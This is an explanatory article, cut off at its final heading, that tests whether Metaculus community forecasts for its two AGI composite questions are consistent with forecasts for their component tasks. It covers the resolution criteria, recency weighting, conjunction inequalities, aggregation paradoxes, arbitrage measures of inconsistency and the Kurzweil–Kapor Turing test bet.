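# Do Metaculus forecasts for AGI agree with its forecasts for the parts of AGI?

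## The two AGI questions on Metaculus and the questions about their parts

Metaculus is a public website where anyone can sign up and forecast future events, mainly in science, technology, health and geopolitics. Two of its questions are about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the general-purpose reasoning and problem-solving that people do. Journalists often quote the answers, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says the AGI forecast is among the site's most cited.

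AGI has no agreed test, so each of the two Metaculus questions uses a list of four tasks instead. They are composite questions, meaning that each resolves (reaches a final answer) only when a single AI system can do all the tasks on its list. Metaculus also has component questions, each about one of the tasks or something close to it. A system cannot do all four tasks before it can do each one, so the forecast date for a composite question should be no earlier than the date for any of its parts. Whether Metaculus forecasts follow this rule depends on exactly what the questions require and what a Metaculus forecast is.

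### How Metaculus turns many forecasts into one date

To forecast a date, a user draws a curve over a range of years, higher where the event seems more likely. The user shapes a bell curve with sliders, and can add a second curve and weight the two if two separate periods seem likely. The ends of the range can be open, so a user who thinks AGI may never arrive can put some probability past the last year. In August 2025 the forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) together put 1.4% on a date after 2199. Unlike traders on a prediction market, users stake no money. They earn scores, which are better the more probability they placed on the correct date.

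Metaculus summarizes a date forecast with three dates. The median is the date by which the forecast gives a 50% chance that the event has happened, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%. In June 2026, Metaculus showed a median of February 2033 for the general AI question, with quartiles of 20 March 2029 and June 2041. The upper quartile is more than eight years after the median, while the lower quartile is just under four years before it. Most forecasts for these two questions are lopsided in this way, because there is a limit to how early AGI can arrive but it could arrive decades after the median.

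Metaculus takes its headline figures from the community prediction, which combines forecasters' curves into one. The site uses only each person's latest forecast and numbers these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1. Forecast number $n$ gets a weight proportional to $e^{\sqrt{n}}$. By default, the community prediction excludes forecasts by bots.

These weights favour recent forecasts very heavily. About 1,900 people have forecast on the general AI question. If all of them still had a forecast standing, the newest one would carry a little over 1% of the total weight, the newest 60 or so would carry half, and the oldest 950 together would carry about two millionths. The headline date is thus mostly the view of the few dozen people who updated last, so it reacts quickly to news. It also means that a composite question and a component question can show different dates partly because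 different people updated their forecasts recently.

As evidence of its accuracy, Metaculus cites the yearly ACX forecasting tournament, where the community prediction scored in the 99.5th percentile in 2023 and the 97.7th in 2024. It also reports that events the community gives a 70% chance happen roughly 70% of the time. All of this evidence comes from resolved questions. Neither AGI question has resolved, and nobody can yet check how well a crowd predicts the date of something a decade away.

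### The weakly general AI question

Question 3479 is the older of the two. A user called Anthony, presumably Anthony Aguirre, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) on 18 January 2020. A copy from March 2023, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), preserves an earlier text in full. Under that text a single system has to meet four conditions:

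1. It reliably passes a Turing test, a conversation in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. The test must be of the type that would win the silver prize of the Loebner competition, a contest for chatbots.
2. It scores at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande data set. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, and the system has to work out what the pronoun refers to.
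3. It reaches the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the US college admission exam, from about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that took a score of 600. The system sees only images of the exam pages, and its training data may contain fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen image and the standard controls, and explores all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

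According to the question's text, a typical college-educated person can do each of the four tasks easily. The question is about general AI because one system has to do them all. That system must be "unified", meaning it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or name objects and report its progress while it plays the game. This requirement is meant to rule out a bundle of specialised programs behind a shared interface, not to test introspection. In practice it works as a loose fifth condition, which can only make the composite harder to meet than the four tasks taken separately.

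The resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question, can ordinarily be met in two ways. Somebody can demonstrate a system that meets the conditions, or developers can state confidently and credibly that their existing system can meet them. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

The answer is then the date when the developers or others first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes much later. A forecaster can therefore reasonably put some probability on past dates, because the system may already exist even if people have yet to argue over whether it qualifies.

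### The general AI question

Matthew Barnett, who has written several of the site's questions on AI, opened question 5121 on 23 August 2020. Its four conditions are a good deal harder. The weakly general question asks for things that an ordinary graduate finds easy, and Barnett's asks for things that at least some humans can do. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market that uses the same criteria, has an older text in full:

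1. The system reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation test in which the judges actively try to expose the machine. They ask difficult questions that favour the human participants, and both sides can send text, images and audio files.
2. It has general robotic capabilities. Given suitable actuators and instructions written for people, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, on its own.
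3. It averages at least 90% across all the subjects in a large set of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, known as MMLU, and scores at least 75% in every single subject.
4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and others. Only the first program it writes for each problem counts, so it cannot generate many and submit the best.

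A single demonstration, or a "sufficiently similar" one, is enough for the Turing test and the model car. The site's administrators must also think the Turing test is well designed. The unified-system clause is the same as in the older question, except that exam answers and model assembly replace the SAT and the video game.

The three resolution routes also look similar in both questions, but the panel's role differs. In the weakly general question, the panel decides only when people disagree. The general AI question resolves on whichever comes first of a demonstration, a statement by the developers, or a panel vote by Barnett and two experts. Only Metaculus administrators can formally resolve a question, so they would presumably enter the panel's decision.

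Under the second route, a laboratory could settle either composite with a credible statement that its system can do all four things, even if nobody had held the two-hour conversation or built the car. A component question that requires a documented test could therefore, in principle, stay open after the composite has resolved.

### What Metaculus has changed in the wording

The wording of both questions has changed. The most substantial edit to the general AI question concerns the exams. The version on Manifold requires a 90% average and at least 75% in every subject. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, dated 15 March 2026, keeps only the average. It is unclear exactly when this changed. The newer text links to an archived page about the model car, dated 9 January 2025, so somebody edited the question after that day, though not necessarily this clause.

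The change matters because a system can have a high average despite a low score in one subject. A system that scored 60% in one field and 95% in most others would fail the old condition but could pass the new one.

Metaculus also moved the question's closing date from 24 December 2199 to 2080. The old date was still in place in August 2025, and the scale on the March 2026 copy already ended in 2079, so the change probably came between those months. The conditions did not change. All the quartiles of recent years fall before 2050, so shortening the scale hardly affects them. Old forecasts now expire sooner, because Metaculus by default withdraws a forecast once 10% of a question's lifetime has passed without an update. For this question, that period has fallen from about 18 years to about six. Those old forecasts already counted for very little because of the recency weights.

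The main thing removed from the weakly general question was the limit on SAT exams in the training data, which was in the March 2023 copy but is not in the current text. Commenters on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* pointed out that large language models probably all have SAT questions somewhere in their training data, and that no developer would remove them just to satisfy a forecasting site. A system could have been far better at mathematics than the condition required and still have failed because of its training data. An earlier text of the same question also used the phrase "an artificial general intelligence" for the thing it defined, where later ones have "AI system". The general AI question was renamed in a similar way, and its web address still contains the older title.

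Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and is cautious about editing them on open questions, because changing their meaning can spoil the scores of forecasters who relied on the old text. Its guidance favours edits that are made early, repair a contradiction or fill a gap. Dropping the SAT limit and the 75% floor fits that guidance only loosely, since both questions had been open for years. But both edits removed a requirement, so any system that met the old criteria would also meet the new ones. If the edits affected the forecasts at all, they should have moved the predicted dates earlier.

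### The forecasts since 2020

The earliest figures come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which Lifeboat (2023) reposted on 18 July 2023. Figures with quartiles are available from 2025 on, including those on Metaculus' page for the older question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

The newest reading, from a Metaculus listing of the two questions side by side, was taken after the June 2026 reading and no later than 26 October 2026. It must be later than the June one because the weakly general question had 682 comments, up from 617 in June.

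| Date of reading | General AI question: median (quartiles) | Weakly general AI question: median (quartiles) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | not yet open | about 2050 | The Decoder |
| Mid-2022 | mid-2057 | Oct 2042 | The Decoder |
| July 2023 | Oct 2031 | Jan 2026 | The Decoder |
| January 2025 | – | 11 Dec 2026 (10 Sep 2025 – 5 Oct 2029) | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | 4 Apr 2030 (10 Oct 2026 – 18 Apr 2038) | – | Metaculus |
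| July 2025 | – | 2 May 2027 (28 Dec 2025 – 9 May 2030) | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | Jul 2032 (28 Nov 2027 – Dec 2041) | – | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | – | 19 Apr 2027 (9 Jan 2026 – 5 Jun 2030) | Metaculus |
| About 30 October 2025 | Jun 2033 (13 Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) | 17 Oct 2027 | Anthony |
| 15 March 2026 | Sep 2032 | – | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | Feb 2033 (20 Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) | 23 Jun 2028 (11 Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | Metaculus |
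| Between June and 26 October 2026 | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 – 1 Nov 2029) | Metaculus |

The biggest change came in the year to July 2023, when the general AI median fell by about 25 years and the weakly general one by almost 17. The Decoder attributed this to the progress of language models, which seems right, though the early numbers were also unreliable. Only about 20 people had forecast on the weakly general question at the start, compared with 747 by July 2023.

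The forecasts then moved later for a while. Between July 2023 and June 2026, the weakly general median moved almost two and a half years later, so forecasters kept expecting the system in roughly two years' time. The general AI median moved from April 2030 to June 2033 during 2025 and stayed near there until the summer of 2026. In March 2026 it was September 2032. The easier exam condition was in place by then, so if that edit came during the winter, it made little difference.

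Then, in less than five months, the median for general AI moved 27 months earlier, to November 2030, and the median for weakly general AI moved more than nine months earlier, to September 2027. The upper quartile for general AI moved further, from 2041 to 2036, so forecasters evidently thought a long delay was less likely than before.

The gap between the two composites has also narrowed. It was nearly 15 years in mid-2022 and a little over three at the start of 2025, then widened to more than five and a half by October 2025. In the newest reading it is back to a little over three. General AI has the later date in every one of these readings, which is reassuring, since it is plainly the harder question. The dates are given to the day, but the forecasts are far less precise than that. Each date is the point where a smooth curve crosses 25, 50 or 75%, and for general AI the middle half of the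 probability spans more than eight years.

If the newest reading dates from October, its lower quartile for weakly general AI, 23 September 2026, had already passed. That would mean forecasters gave a one-in-four chance that someone had already announced a qualifying system that Metaculus had not yet recognised.

### Component questions for the eight conditions

The texts of the two AGI questions barely link their conditions to the questions about their parts. The weakly general question refers to one "closely-related question", on Montezuma's Revenge. The best-known component question for the general AI question is Barnett's own later one, about a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test. He considered it a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI than the one people had been citing.

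A component question is an exact counterpart of a condition if meeting the composite always means meeting the component too. A near counterpart resembles the condition but may be harder, easier or have different rules. Barnett's Turing test question is a near counterpart because it requires judges with expert knowledge of how AI systems fail and question 5121 does not. In the table, "none found" means the composite's text mentions no separate question for that condition.

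| Composite | Condition | Component question |
|---|---|---|
| General AI (5121) | Two-hour adversarial Turing test | 11861, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* |
| General AI (5121) | Robotic assembly of a model car | None found |
| General AI (5121) | 90% average on the MMLU exams | None found |
| General AI (5121) | 90% on interview-level APPS problems | None found |
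| Weakly general AI (3479) | Loebner-type Turing test | None found |
| Weakly general AI (3479) | 90% on Winograd schemas | None found |
| Weakly general AI (3479) | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | None found |
| Weakly general AI (3479) | All 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge | A question on learning the same game, which 3479 mentions without giving its number or title |

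## What consistency requires of the dates

Let $T$ be the date a composite question resolves to, and let $T_1, \dots, T_n$ be the dates on which some AI system first does each of its $n$ parts. On date $T$ one system can do all of them, so

$$T \ge \max(T_1, \dots, T_n).$$

Nobody knows these dates yet, so a forecast gives probabilities for them. Write $F(t)$ for the probability that the composite has happened by date $t$, and $F_i(t)$ for the probability that part $i$ has. In every possible future where the composite has happened by date $t$, all the parts have happened too. The composite therefore cannot be more likely than its least likely part:

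$$F(t) \le \min(F_1(t), \dots, F_n(t)) \quad \text{for every date } t.$$

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) includes this inequality among ten rules for checking whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other.

Every quartile of the composite, not only the median, must be no earlier than the same quartile of each part. If the composite's curve is never above the part's curve, it cannot reach 25%, 50%, 75% or any other level sooner. An inversion, where a composite question has an earlier forecast than one of its parts, can occur at one quartile and not at another. Suppose a part has quartiles of 2029, 2031 and 2033, and the composite has 2028, 2032 and 2040. The medians are in the right order, but the composite reaches 25% a year before the part does. This happens easily when forecasters are less certain about the composite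 than about the part.

In principle the rule also holds at the 1% and 99% points, but forecasts are less reliable there. *Metaculus and medians*, a blog post about forecasts of the 2022 monkeypox outbreak, suggests that people think carefully about the middle of their curves and very little about the extremes. An inversion at a quartile is therefore better evidence than one far out in the tail.

Some component questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline, not when it will happen. If a part has probability $p$ of happening by date $D$, the composite's probability by $D$ cannot exceed $p$. So if a part has a 30% chance of happening before 2030, the composite's median cannot be before 2030.

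### Reading a probability from the quartiles

The deadline form requires the composite's probability at the deadline. Metaculus can display a date forecast as a cumulative curve, which gives the probability for any date. Archived copies usually have only the quartiles, so the reader has to interpolate, most simply with a straight line between two of them.

Take the newest reading for the general AI question, with a lower quartile of 26 March 2028 and a median of 8 November 2030. The two dates are 957 days apart, and 1 January 2030 comes 646 days after the first. The probability before 2030 is then roughly

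$$25\% + 25\% \times \frac{646}{957} \approx 42\%.$$

The real curve is not a straight line. A bell curve through the same points gives about 41%, and a curve with a long right tail gives about 44%, so the choice of shape changes the result by only a few percentage points here. But the community prediction combines many people's curves and could have bumps, so the quartiles guarantee only that the probability is between 25% and 50%.

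If a component question showed a 35% chance before 2030, the composite's interpolated 42% would suggest an inversion but not prove it. A component at 20% would prove it, because the composite has to be above 25% by 2030. Interpolation isn't possible outside the quartiles, so for a 2027 deadline the reading shows only that the composite is below 25%.

Both forecasts should also come from about the same day. The general AI median moved so much after June 2026 that comparing a June figure for the composite with a later figure for a part could create an inversion or hide one.

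### Four parts and one system

The inequality gives only an upper limit. How far below it the composite should be depends on whether the parts tend to happen together.

Suppose each of four parts has a 50% chance of happening before 2030. If they are independent, the chance that all four happen is $0.5^4$, or 6.25%. If they always happen together, as they would if one breakthrough delivered all of them, the chance is 50%. It could even be zero if success in some parts went with failure in others. In general, the chance that all $n$ parts have happened is at least $F_1(t) + \dots + F_n(t) - (n-1)$, or zero if that sum is negative.

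| Chances of the four parts before 2030 | All four, lowest possible | All four, if independent | All four, highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0% | 6.25% | 50% |
| 84%, 84%, 84%, 84% | 36% | 50% | 84% |
| 95%, 95%, 95%, 50% | 35% | 43% | 50% |

The middle row shows that four independent parts need a probability of about 84% each for an even chance of all four. Assuming independence is too pessimistic for the AGI questions, since better language models help with exams, coding and conversation at once. But building a model car also takes progress in robotics, so assuming perfect agreement between the parts is too optimistic, at least for the general AI question.

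In the bottom row, three parts are nearly certain, so the limits are close together. The probability of the composite is then close to that of the fourth part, and it matters much less whether the parts are independent. When a composite's other conditions are nearly certain, the most important comparison is therefore between its date and the date of its latest part.

These figures are for all four tasks having been done by *some* system, possibly a different one each time. Both AGI questions require a single unified system. Imagine that four specialised programs do the four tasks in 2027, 2028, 2029 and 2030, and that a system able to do all of them arrives in 2032. The latest part has a date of 2030 and the composite has a date of 2032. In terms of probability,

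$$F(t) = P(\text{all parts done by } t) \times P(\text{one system does all by } t \mid \text{all parts done by } t).$$

Multiplying the 43% from the table by, say, a 70% chance that one system can do everything by then gives the composite a probability of 30%. The single-system clause removes the lower limit on the composite's probability but not the upper limit, so the composite could be unlikely even if all four parts were certain.

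So the clause cannot justify an inversion. It makes even a tie between the composite and its latest part a little suspicious, because a tie allows no time for a delay and no chance that another part comes last. The delay might be short, though. If the last task is much harder than the others, the first system to do it may be general enough to do the rest too.

### Exact and near counterparts

The derivation assumes that each part is a condition as defined in the composite question. A component question on Metaculus has its own wording, so the rule applies in full only if that wording defines exactly the same condition.

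A component that is easier than the composite's condition in every respect still counts as "exact", even if the wording differs, because any system that meets the composite also meets the component. The dating rules also matter. Both AGI questions use the date when the system was first publicly described. If a component used the date of a documented test instead, the same system could give the composite a date in March and the component a date in September.

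With a near counterpart, the composite might happen while the component stays open. Let $\varepsilon(t)$ be the probability of that situation on date $t$. Then

$$F(t) \le F_i(t) + \varepsilon(t).$$

Even a near counterpart is informative. If the composite has a 42% chance of happening before 2030 and a near counterpart has a 30% chance, both forecasts can be right only if there is at least a 12% chance that, at the start of 2030, the composite has happened and the counterpart has not. A reader can compare the two sets of resolution criteria to judge whether 12% is believable. It may be if the counterpart requires expert judges and a formal test, but it probably isn't if the criteria differ only in small details.

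No such judgment is needed for an inversion against an exact counterpart. If the readings are from the same time and the interpolation is sound, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

Passing the test means much less than failing it, since many bad forecasts pass. Someone who gives 50% to every question passes, and Paleka and colleagues point out that this answer also passes three of their other checks. A forecast can also be implausibly late and still pass. If each of four parts has a 95% chance of happening before 2030, a 5% chance for the composite is consistent with the rule. But the chance that all four parts happen by then would be at least 80%, so the forecasts would imply that in at least 15 out of 16 futures where all four have happened, no single system could do everything.

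Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that prompted a language model with several related questions and adjusted the answers to fit together better. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent under the rules used to adjust them, but not reliably more accurate.

### Medians that do not subtract

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post, compared Metaculus's median dates for weakly general AI (14 April 2026) and general AI (26 January 2031), which are about 57 months apart. On a separate Metaculus question, the forecast for the time between weak AGI and superintelligent AI was 25.82 months. The post reports that this question defined the later system in the same way as the general AI question, but that its meaning of weak AGI was unclear.

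One commenter replied that the median of a difference need not equal the difference of the medians, even if the same people answer all three questions and each of them is consistent. This is correct, and three equally likely futures are enough to show it:

| Future | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 2032 | 6 years |
| B | 2027 | 2029 | 2 years |
| C | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |

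The median for weakly general AI is 2027 and the median for general AI is 2032, five years later. The median gap is only two years. Nothing is inconsistent, and the mismatch is about as large as the one in the post. (Averages do subtract: the average dates are three years apart, and the average gap is three years.)

The defence can explain gaps but not inversions. General AI comes later in all three futures, so its median is later too. More generally, if one date is not earlier than another in any possible future, none of its quantiles can be earlier than the other's matching quantile. So if a forecaster believes that a composite requires a part, the arithmetic of medians cannot explain why they put the composite's median first.

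### How consistent people can produce an inversion

The rule also has to survive the combining of forecasts into a community prediction. It does if the same people answer both questions with the same weights. Suppose forecaster $j$ has weight $w_j$ and gives the composite a probability no higher than the part's at every date. Then

$$\sum_j w_j F^{(j)}_{\text{composite}}(t) \le \sum_j w_j F^{(j)}_{\text{part}}(t),$$

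because each term on the left is no larger than the matching term on the right. The same goes for a weighted median of the forecasters' probabilities, since lowering some of the numbers in a list cannot raise its median.

Both assumptions are necessary. Here are three invented forecasters, each of whom makes the composite 10 points less likely than the part:

| Forecaster | Part before 2030 | Composite before 2030 |
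|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 70% |
| Omar | 50% | 40% |
| Lena | 20% | 10% |
| Simple average | 50% | 40% |

Now suppose Ruth never forecasts the part and Lena never forecasts the composite. The average for the part is (50 + 20) / 2 = 35%, and the average for the composite is (70 + 40) / 2 = 55%. The medians are now inverted, with the composite's before 2030 and the part's after it, although nobody has made a mistake.

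Giving forecasters different weights on the two questions can have the same effect, even when all three forecasters answer both. With three forecasts, Metaculus's recency formula gives the oldest about 22% of the weight, the middle one 33% and the newest 45%. If Ruth was the last to update on the composite and the first on the part, and Lena did the opposite, the weighted averages are 47% for the composite and 43% for the part. The distortion can be larger with hundreds of forecasters, because their weights differ far more.

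Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues give an example of the same problem in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*. Three judges each answer only two of three questions, and none contradicts themselves, but their averages put one event at 10% and the combination of that event with another at 20%. According to *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, simple averaging requires every expert to answer every question and to be coherent, meaning that the expert's probabilities fit together.

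Metaculus enforces neither. Even when it puts closely related questions on one page, it lets users skip some and does not force the combined forecasts to agree. In an example on its help page, the community prediction falls from 60% to 50% because one of three people withdraws a forecast, even though the other two have not changed their minds.

An inversion in the community predictions is thus evidence that the two published forecasts cannot both be right, but it is much weaker evidence that any individual forecaster is confused. Showing that a forecaster is confused would require comparing their answers to both questions, given at about the same time.

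### Measuring the size of an inversion

A very small inversion could be noise. One way to measure an inversion's size is by how much money a bettor could make from it without risk. In the invented example, suppose the 55% and 35% are the prices, in cents, of tickets that pay a dollar if the composite or the part, respectively, happens before 2030. The bettor sells the composite ticket for 55 cents and buys the part ticket for 35, keeping 20 cents. If both events happen, the two payouts cancel, and if neither happens, there are no payouts. If only the part happens, the bettor gains another dollar. The composite cannot happen without the part, so the bettor always makes at least 20 cents.

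If the prices never moved, the bettor could repeat this forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market maker who changes the price with every trade, and they measure an inconsistency by the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee. They give a formula for two questions that must have the same answer. It also works for an inversion, because the extra possible outcome, in which only the part happens, only increases the bettor's profit. With $c$ for the composite's probability and $p$ for the part's, and $c > p$, the guaranteed profit is

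$$V = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{cp} + \sqrt{(1-c)(1-p)}\right).$$

Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for a violation at 0.01, which is about the size of the error in giving two mutually exclusive events 50% and 60%, a total of 110%. The inversion of 55% over 35% scores 0.041, about four times the threshold. The inversion of 47% over 43%, which came from recency weights, scores only 0.0016. The measure is stricter near the extremes, so 5% over 1%, also a difference of four points, scores 0.016 and counts as a violation. They also have a statistical measure, the number of standard deviations between the answers and those of a forecaster who runs a model of the world many times and counts the outcomes.

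For comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the conjunction rule by more than the threshold in about a quarter of their tests, which covered both the lower and upper limits.

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) measures how far a set of probabilities is from the nearest consistent set. With squared distance, the nearest consistent pair to 55% and 35% is 45% for both, and the distance is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$. The paper also presents a theorem, proved earlier by Predd and others, that replacing an inconsistent forecast with the nearest consistent one improves its score whatever happens. Under a scoring rule that penalises squared errors, the correction in this example reduces the total penalty by 0.02 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.22 if only the part happens.

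The theorem does not show which forecast was wrong. Moving both to 45% is a compromise, and the right figure for both might be 35% or 55%. A question with more or better-informed forecasters should arguably be corrected less, and Hess and Levine allow for such weights. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* instead weights each person by how consistent their own answers are. This would not help with Ruth, Omar and Lena, who are each consistent.

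A commenter on the forum post about AI timelines suggested that the site might have unexploited opportunities for arbitrage, which means riskless profit from mismatched prices. But the site has no trading, so nobody can make the two forecasts consistent by collecting that profit. Its scores reward users for making their own forecasts consistent, but not for keeping the community predictions consistent.

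These measures apply to probabilities at a deadline, so an inversion in years must first be converted to a difference in probability. In the newest general AI forecast, probability rises by about 10 percentage points a year just before the median and about 4 points a year after it. An inversion of one year near the median therefore corresponds to between 4 and 10 points, at or below the threshold Paleka and colleagues use. An inversion of three years would correspond to roughly 12 to 30 points and would be hard to dismiss as noise.

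## The two-hour adversarial Turing test

The general AI question's first condition is a longer, harder version of the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. The closest component question is number 11861, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Barnett opened it on 19 July 2022, almost two years after the general AI question.

### How question 11861 differs from the condition

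Both tests last two hours, and in both the judges try to expose the machine. Most of the other details differ:

| | General AI question, first condition | Question 11861 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two hours | At least two consecutive hours with the judges |
| Judges | Anyone, with instructions to ask hard questions | Experts on current AI and how it fails |
| Human participants | Anyone | Experts too, who must try to show that they are human |
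| Pass mark | "Reliably" passes, with no figure; one demonstration is enough | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the human participants |
| Media | Text, images and audio files | Any format that allows natural language |
| Evidence | A demonstration, a developer's statement or a panel vote | A credible published document about the test |

The biggest difference is expertise in how AI systems fail. Judges who have it can aim their questions at those failures, and human participants who have it can give answers that would be hard for an AI to copy.

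The pass mark in question 11861 is more lenient than it looks. The AI passes if at least half the judges name a person as the likeliest impostor. If five people and one AI take part, a judge who guessed would name the AI one time in six, but the AI would still pass if half the judges named it, which is three times the rate expected from guessing. With only one human participant, the mark is stricter, because at least half the judges must find the AI more human than that person.

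Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the other. A system could convince ordinary judges for two hours, which would meet the general AI condition, but fail against experts. An AI could also pass a text-only test with experts and resolve question 11861 without being tested with images or audio. Metaculus administrators might still accept that test for the general AI question, which allows a "sufficiently similar" one.

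Question 11861 is only a near counterpart for the consistency rule, because the general AI question could resolve while 11861 stays open. This could happen if the general AI question's test used lay judges, or if that question resolved on a developer's statement without any test. Question 11861 also takes its date from the document reporting the test, which could appear months after the first public description of the system. An inversion of several months would therefore not prove that either forecast was wrong. A longer inversion would be harder to justify, because a system that can fool ordinary people for two hours and also build a model car would probably not take many years to fool experts.

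### The forecasts for question 11861

In autumn 2025 the two forecasts were in the right order. The September forecast for question 11861 comes from Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which lists 11861 as a similar question.

| Reading | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI, August 2025 | 28 Nov 2027 | Jul 2032 | Dec 2041 |
| Question 11861, September 2025 | 29 Sep 2026 | 11 Apr 2029 | Dec 2033 |
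| General AI, about 30 October 2025 | 13 Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 |
| Question 11861, late October 2025 | 9 Nov 2026 | 10 May 2029 | Oct 2033 |

In October, the general AI forecast was later than the Turing test forecast by 23 months at the lower quartile, about four years at the median and almost 12 years at the upper quartile. So forecasters expected a long wait between a very good conversational AI and a system that could do everything on the list.

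Only 175 people had forecast on question 11861. If all their forecasts were still active, Metaculus's recency weighting would give the newest one about 4% of the total weight, compared with a little over 1% on the general AI question. One person can therefore move this component's date much more easily.

An inversion was most likely between 2022 and 2024, when question 11861 was new and the general AI median was falling fast. The general AI median was October 2031 in July 2023, so an inversion then would have required a Turing test median later than October 2031. No dated reading of question 11861 from those years has been found, so it is unclear whether an inversion occurred. No dated figures from any year show one.

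One undated reading comes from the description of Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market about a similar test. It gives a Metaculus median of July 2028 when the market opened, presumably for question 11861. The market offered 2024 as a possible answer, so it probably opened in 2023 or 2024. No dated reading of the general AI median is earlier than April 2030, so that median was probably later than the Turing test median at the time.

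The lower quartiles may have come closer. In February 2025 the general AI question's lower quartile was 10 October 2026, 11 days after that of the Turing test question (11861) in September. There is no February reading for the Turing test question, but if its lower quartile had been two weeks later than in September, there would have been a small inversion.

There is no 2026 reading for question 11861 either. In the newest reading, the general AI median had moved to 8 November 2030, still 18 months later than the Turing test median recorded in October 2025. The order could have reversed only if forecasters delayed the Turing test by more than 18 months during a year in which they brought general AI forward by two and a half years, which is possible but would be odd.

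### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

Metaculus has another question about a two-hour Turing test. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass one by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and will go to the winner's chosen charity. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. Barnett (2020) wrote Metaculus question 3648, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, which asks whether an AI will pass the bet's test before 2030.

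*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each join the committee or appoint someone in their place, and those two members choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human participants whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each of the three people by text for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in one trial. A session has at least three trials, so it includes at least 72 hours of interviews.

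At the end of a trial, the computer has to do two things:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

The committee may choose experts as judges but does not have to. The rules do not specify whether the computer must succeed in every trial of a session or only in one. Kurzweil can call for sessions before 2029 if he raises the money for them, and the final session is to take place in 2029.

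In late October 2025, Metaculus gave the computer an 85% chance of passing before 2030, based on forecasts from 525 people. For question 11861, interpolating between the median and the upper quartile gives about a 54% chance before 2030. The same method gives about 32% for general AI.

| Event before 2030 | Probability in late October 2025 |
|---|---|
| A computer passes the Kurzweil–Kapor test | 85% |
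| An AI passes a long, informed, adversarial test (11861) | about 54% |
| General AI (5121) | about 32% |

The general AI figure is below both of the others, so there is no inversion here either. The 31-point gap between the two Turing tests is harder to explain, because the bet's pass mark is the stricter one. If two judges ranked the computer last, its median rank would be last, and no person could have an equally low median because only one judge would be left to rank somebody else last. At least two judges must therefore have ranked a passing computer above at least one of the three people, which is enough for question 11861.

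A pass in the bet would also count for question 11861 if the judges and human participants were experts and somebody published a credible report. Both forecasts can be right only if there is at least a 31% chance that, when 2030 begins, a computer has passed the bet's test and no AI has passed an expert one. That chance seems too high, because Kapor or his representative helps choose the judges and has every reason to want people who are hard to fool. The session planned for 2029 makes a test more likely, but with experts on the panel it could resolve both questions.

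The difference may come partly from who was forecasting. A November 2025 copy of Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* shows a 52% chance that AI will pass the bet's test by the end of 2029. That is 33 points below Metaculus's forecast, and differences in wording can hardly explain the gap because both forecasts are about the same bet. Manifold's figure is almost the same as Metaculus's for the expert version.

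Manifold's own market on a high-quality test, *AGI When?*, is even less steady. Its average answer went from 2032 in December 2025 to 2046 by May 2026, while the general AI median on Metaculus stayed near early 2033. The market is unsteady partly because Manifold displays an average, which a small chance of a very late date can raise a lot. At one point it displayed 2031 even though traders gave a 62% chance to the years 2025 to 2029.

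General AI could have had an 80% chance before 2030 without looking suspicious next to the bet, but anything much above 54% would have needed an explanation when compared with question 11861. Question 11861 is the better comparison because it was written as a definition of AGI and gives the tighter limit. However, forecasts for such similar tests should not be 31 points apart, so an inversion of 10 or 15 points against either one would be weak evidence.

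### What the experiments have shown

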